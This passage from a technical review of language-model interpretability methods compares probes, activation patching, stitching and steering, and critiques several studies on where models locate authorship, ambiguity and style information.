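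Linear probes two-thirds of the way through the models had a median $d'$ of 1.35 for chat messages, 2.66 for newspaper articles and 3.70 for textbook summaries. The post-trained models' answers had $d'$ values between −1.01 and 0.68 when the models received the same plain prompt as the base models. Post-training lowered $d'$ by 0.34 on average, but only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a decrease with all three wordings Laubrock tried.

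The probes establish that clues to who wrote the texts were still readable deep in the network and that the models used them poorly when answering. They don't show that the models had identified who wrote the texts. A classifier based on word frequencies did at least as well on the chat messages, and so did a probe on the average of the input embeddings, before any layer had processed the text.

Laubrock joined the lower layers of a base model to the upper layers of its fine-tuned version to find out where post-training acts. This needs no stitching map, because both versions come from the same pretrained weights. In OLMo 2 and Apertus, the two models tested this way, the weights responsible for the change were in the early layers. Laubrock also patched activations from one version into the other. From the middle of the network onwards, activations at the positions after the text (the question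 and the answer cue) transferred the change, but activations at the text itself did not.

Both the early weights and the later activations are correct answers to where the change is located, because early weights produce it and activations at later positions carry it through the second half of the network. A probe trained on the text's own tokens could miss the change altogether.

Laubrock can't share the German texts, but found a similar pattern with public data on whether negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", are true. In every model, probes could detect almost perfectly whether a statement was true, but several base models failed to use this information in their answers. Here, post-training repaired the failure. The weights responsible for the repair were in the middle layers, and by mid-depth the repair was again at the positions after the statement.

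A training experiment distinguishes the information a probe can read from the information a model uses to answer. Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and about 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of news texts. The model's answers improved for newspaper and textbook texts but became inverted for chat messages, while the probes at the text positions changed little. The answers probably became inverted because signs of AI writing differ between kinds of text. In the Gemma and Qwen models, a probe trained on the newspaper articles also ranked the chat messages the wrong way round.

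### Persistence in the residual stream

These results fit a simple account in which information stays where it was written even after the model copies it elsewhere. In a 20-layer model, for example, layer 5 might gather a property from the context and write it at a certain word. Layer 12 would then copy the property to the last position, where the model produces its answer, and no other layer would read it from the word.

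| Activations taken after | Probe at the word | Patch at the word | Patch at the last position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 1–4 | chance | no effect | no effect |
| Layers 5–11 | perfect | full effect | no effect |
| Layers 12–20 | perfect | no effect | full effect |

A little noise could put the probe's best layer anywhere from 5 to 20. Patching gives layers 5–11 at the word's position and 12–20 at the last position. All three results are correct, but anyone who compared only the peaks would report a disagreement.

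Persistence explains Laubrock's results and the switch from the last word to the line break that Ma and Rui found in Gemma. It doesn't easily explain the late peaks that Lu and colleagues found when they patched the names and the verb, because the effect of patching a word should fade once later positions have read from it. A peak at layer 26 would mean that the answer still depends on later positions reading from those words near the end of the network. This is possible, but it needs testing on more sentences.

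### Similar activations, different predictions

A measure of distance can also miss information that affects the output. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, compared the activations of words such as "bank" in contexts that give them different meanings. In all three models they tested (GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B), the activations for the two meanings were farthest apart in the middle layers and moved closer together in the late ones, but the next-word predictions read off with the logit lens differed most at the end.

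Two activations can be close in cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle between them) and still lead to very different predictions. Suppose the activations are (10, 1) and (10, −1), and the log-odds between two possible next words are four times the second coordinate. The cosine distance is only 0.02, but the first activation gives one of the words a probability of 98% and the second gives it 2%. The distance is small because the activations share a large first coordinate, which has no effect on the choice between the words. A probe would separate these activations easily. Scott and colleagues trained no probes, and they acknowledge that cosine distance can't show whether a linear classifier could tell the meanings apart.

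The late-layer activations for the two meanings of an ambiguous word were also far from identical in their data. The median distance between them fell from 0.55 in the middle layers to 0.48 in the late ones in Llama, and from 0.63 to 0.42 in Qwen. As a control, they measured the distance between activations of the same word in reordered sentences, such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". That distance was only 0.19 in Llama's late layers, so the two meanings were still well separated there.

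Their patching experiment provides less evidence than it appears to. After patches in the late layers, about 95% of the ten most likely next words matched those of the other context, compared with 23% to 41% after patches in the early layers. But replacing the whole residual stream at the position that predicts the next word guarantees success at the final layer, because only the output step remains. It is also unclear which position they patched. One of their example pairs is "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing". These models process text from left to right, so the activations at "bank" are the same in both sentences, and swapping them would change nothing.

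### When both methods point to early layers

Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, report that reading and intervening agree about the layer. They had GPT-4 rewrite real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters in two styles. One had more features that linguists associate with women's writing, such as hedges ("maybe") and tag questions ("isn't it?"), and the other was more direct. Several language models gave simpler and less formal responses to requests in the first style.

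They then examined Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. A probe on activations averaged over the prompt's tokens was at chance for the embeddings, reached 96.2% after the first layer and peaked at 98.8% at layer 5. For patching, they replaced one layer's activations with those from the other version of the same request, and measured the KL divergence between the resulting next-word distribution and the original one:

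| Patched layer | 0 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 15 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean KL divergence | 6.57 | 6.55 | 6.52 | 6.40 | 6.40 | 5.89 | 5.44 |

Van Koevering and Field conclude that the style acts through localisable representations in the early layers. Their data support a stronger effect in early layers than in late ones, but not a precise location. Effects in the early layers differ by less than 3%, and layer 22 still has 83% of the largest effect. With 1,034 pairs of prompts and a standard deviation of about 3.5, each mean has a standard error of roughly 0.11, so chance could explain the order of the early layers but not the drop by layer 22. The probe's accuracy curve is just as flat, never falling below 96% after the first layer.

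The size of the divergence raises another doubt. If it is in nats, the usual unit, a value of 6.5 means that one distribution gives its typical next words about 665 times the probability that the other gives them. Two phrasings of the same request would hardly change the next word that much. Part of the divergence probably comes from the patch disrupting the model's computation, because the two versions often differ in length and a patch can put an activation at a token where it doesn't belong. The divergence between the two unpatched prompts would be a useful baseline.

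The probe's failure at the embeddings is odd too. The two versions use different words, and an average of the embeddings should reveal that, as it did in Laubrock's experiment. If both methods number the layers the same way, patching also had its largest effect at the layer where the probe failed. A difference of one between their numberings would remove that conflict.

Steering gives more direct evidence that the early representation can affect the output. Adding the direction that separates the two styles at layer 5 made the model's text more hesitant, though doubling the strength produced gibberish. Since the reported tests steer only at layer 5, they can't show that steering works better there than at neighbouring layers.

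### Compensation, unused information and abnormal activations

When a patch removes information, later components can compensate and hide a layer's role, but this should matter less when a patch restores information. Hase and colleagues' results make compensation an unlikely explanation for the mismatch in GPT-J. Tracing restores activations, and when they used a method that sets activations to zero instead, the results were still almost unrelated to editing success.

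In their third experiment, Scott and colleagues set the residual stream to zero at one layer and measured the effect on later layers. In Llama, the distance between a word's two meanings fell by at most about 14% on average, while the difference between the predictions fell by 95% or more. Later layers may have partly compensated by rebuilding the separation without restoring its effect on the output. However, some KL divergences in Llama's last layers were infinite even without the intervention, so percentage changes in them are hard to interpret. Zeroing the stream also deletes everything earlier layers had written, so the damage doesn't measure the importance of one layer.

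A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. Lu and colleagues tested this by adding the probe's direction to the activations of Qwen3-0.6B Instruct. None of the 18 wrong subject-control answers changed at any strength they tried, and they infer that the model doesn't use this direction to produce its output. Their controls suggest a simpler possibility. In all the models except the 14-billion-parameter one, the subject-control probe did much worse on verbs missing from its training data, so it may have learned that "promised" goes with the first name. Adding a direction that encodes the verb "promised" wouldn't necessarily change which person the model picks as the one leaving. The probe layers for the three smaller models in the table above have the same weakness. In the 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell only from 0.958 to 0.944 on new verbs, so steering that model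 would be a better test.

Patches can also have an effect because they create activations that the model never produces in normal use. Laubrock guarded against this by checking that the joined models still predicted ordinary text well and that the two versions' activations had a similar geometry. Lu and colleagues saw this problem when strong steering pushed the model towards whichever answer option it already favoured, regardless of the sentence.

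Causal tracing may also have a version of this problem, since it adds noise to the subject of the prompt. In one of Hase and colleagues' five editing tasks, the edit had to make GPT-J give the right answer to the noised prompt. Tracing predicted editing success better in this task than in the other four, but it still explained only about 3% more of the variance than the choice of layer did. By comparing the tasks, they ruled out the target answer and the direction of the change as causes, leaving the noise as the remaining explanation. Tracing results may therefore be partly specific to how a model processes a damaged prompt.
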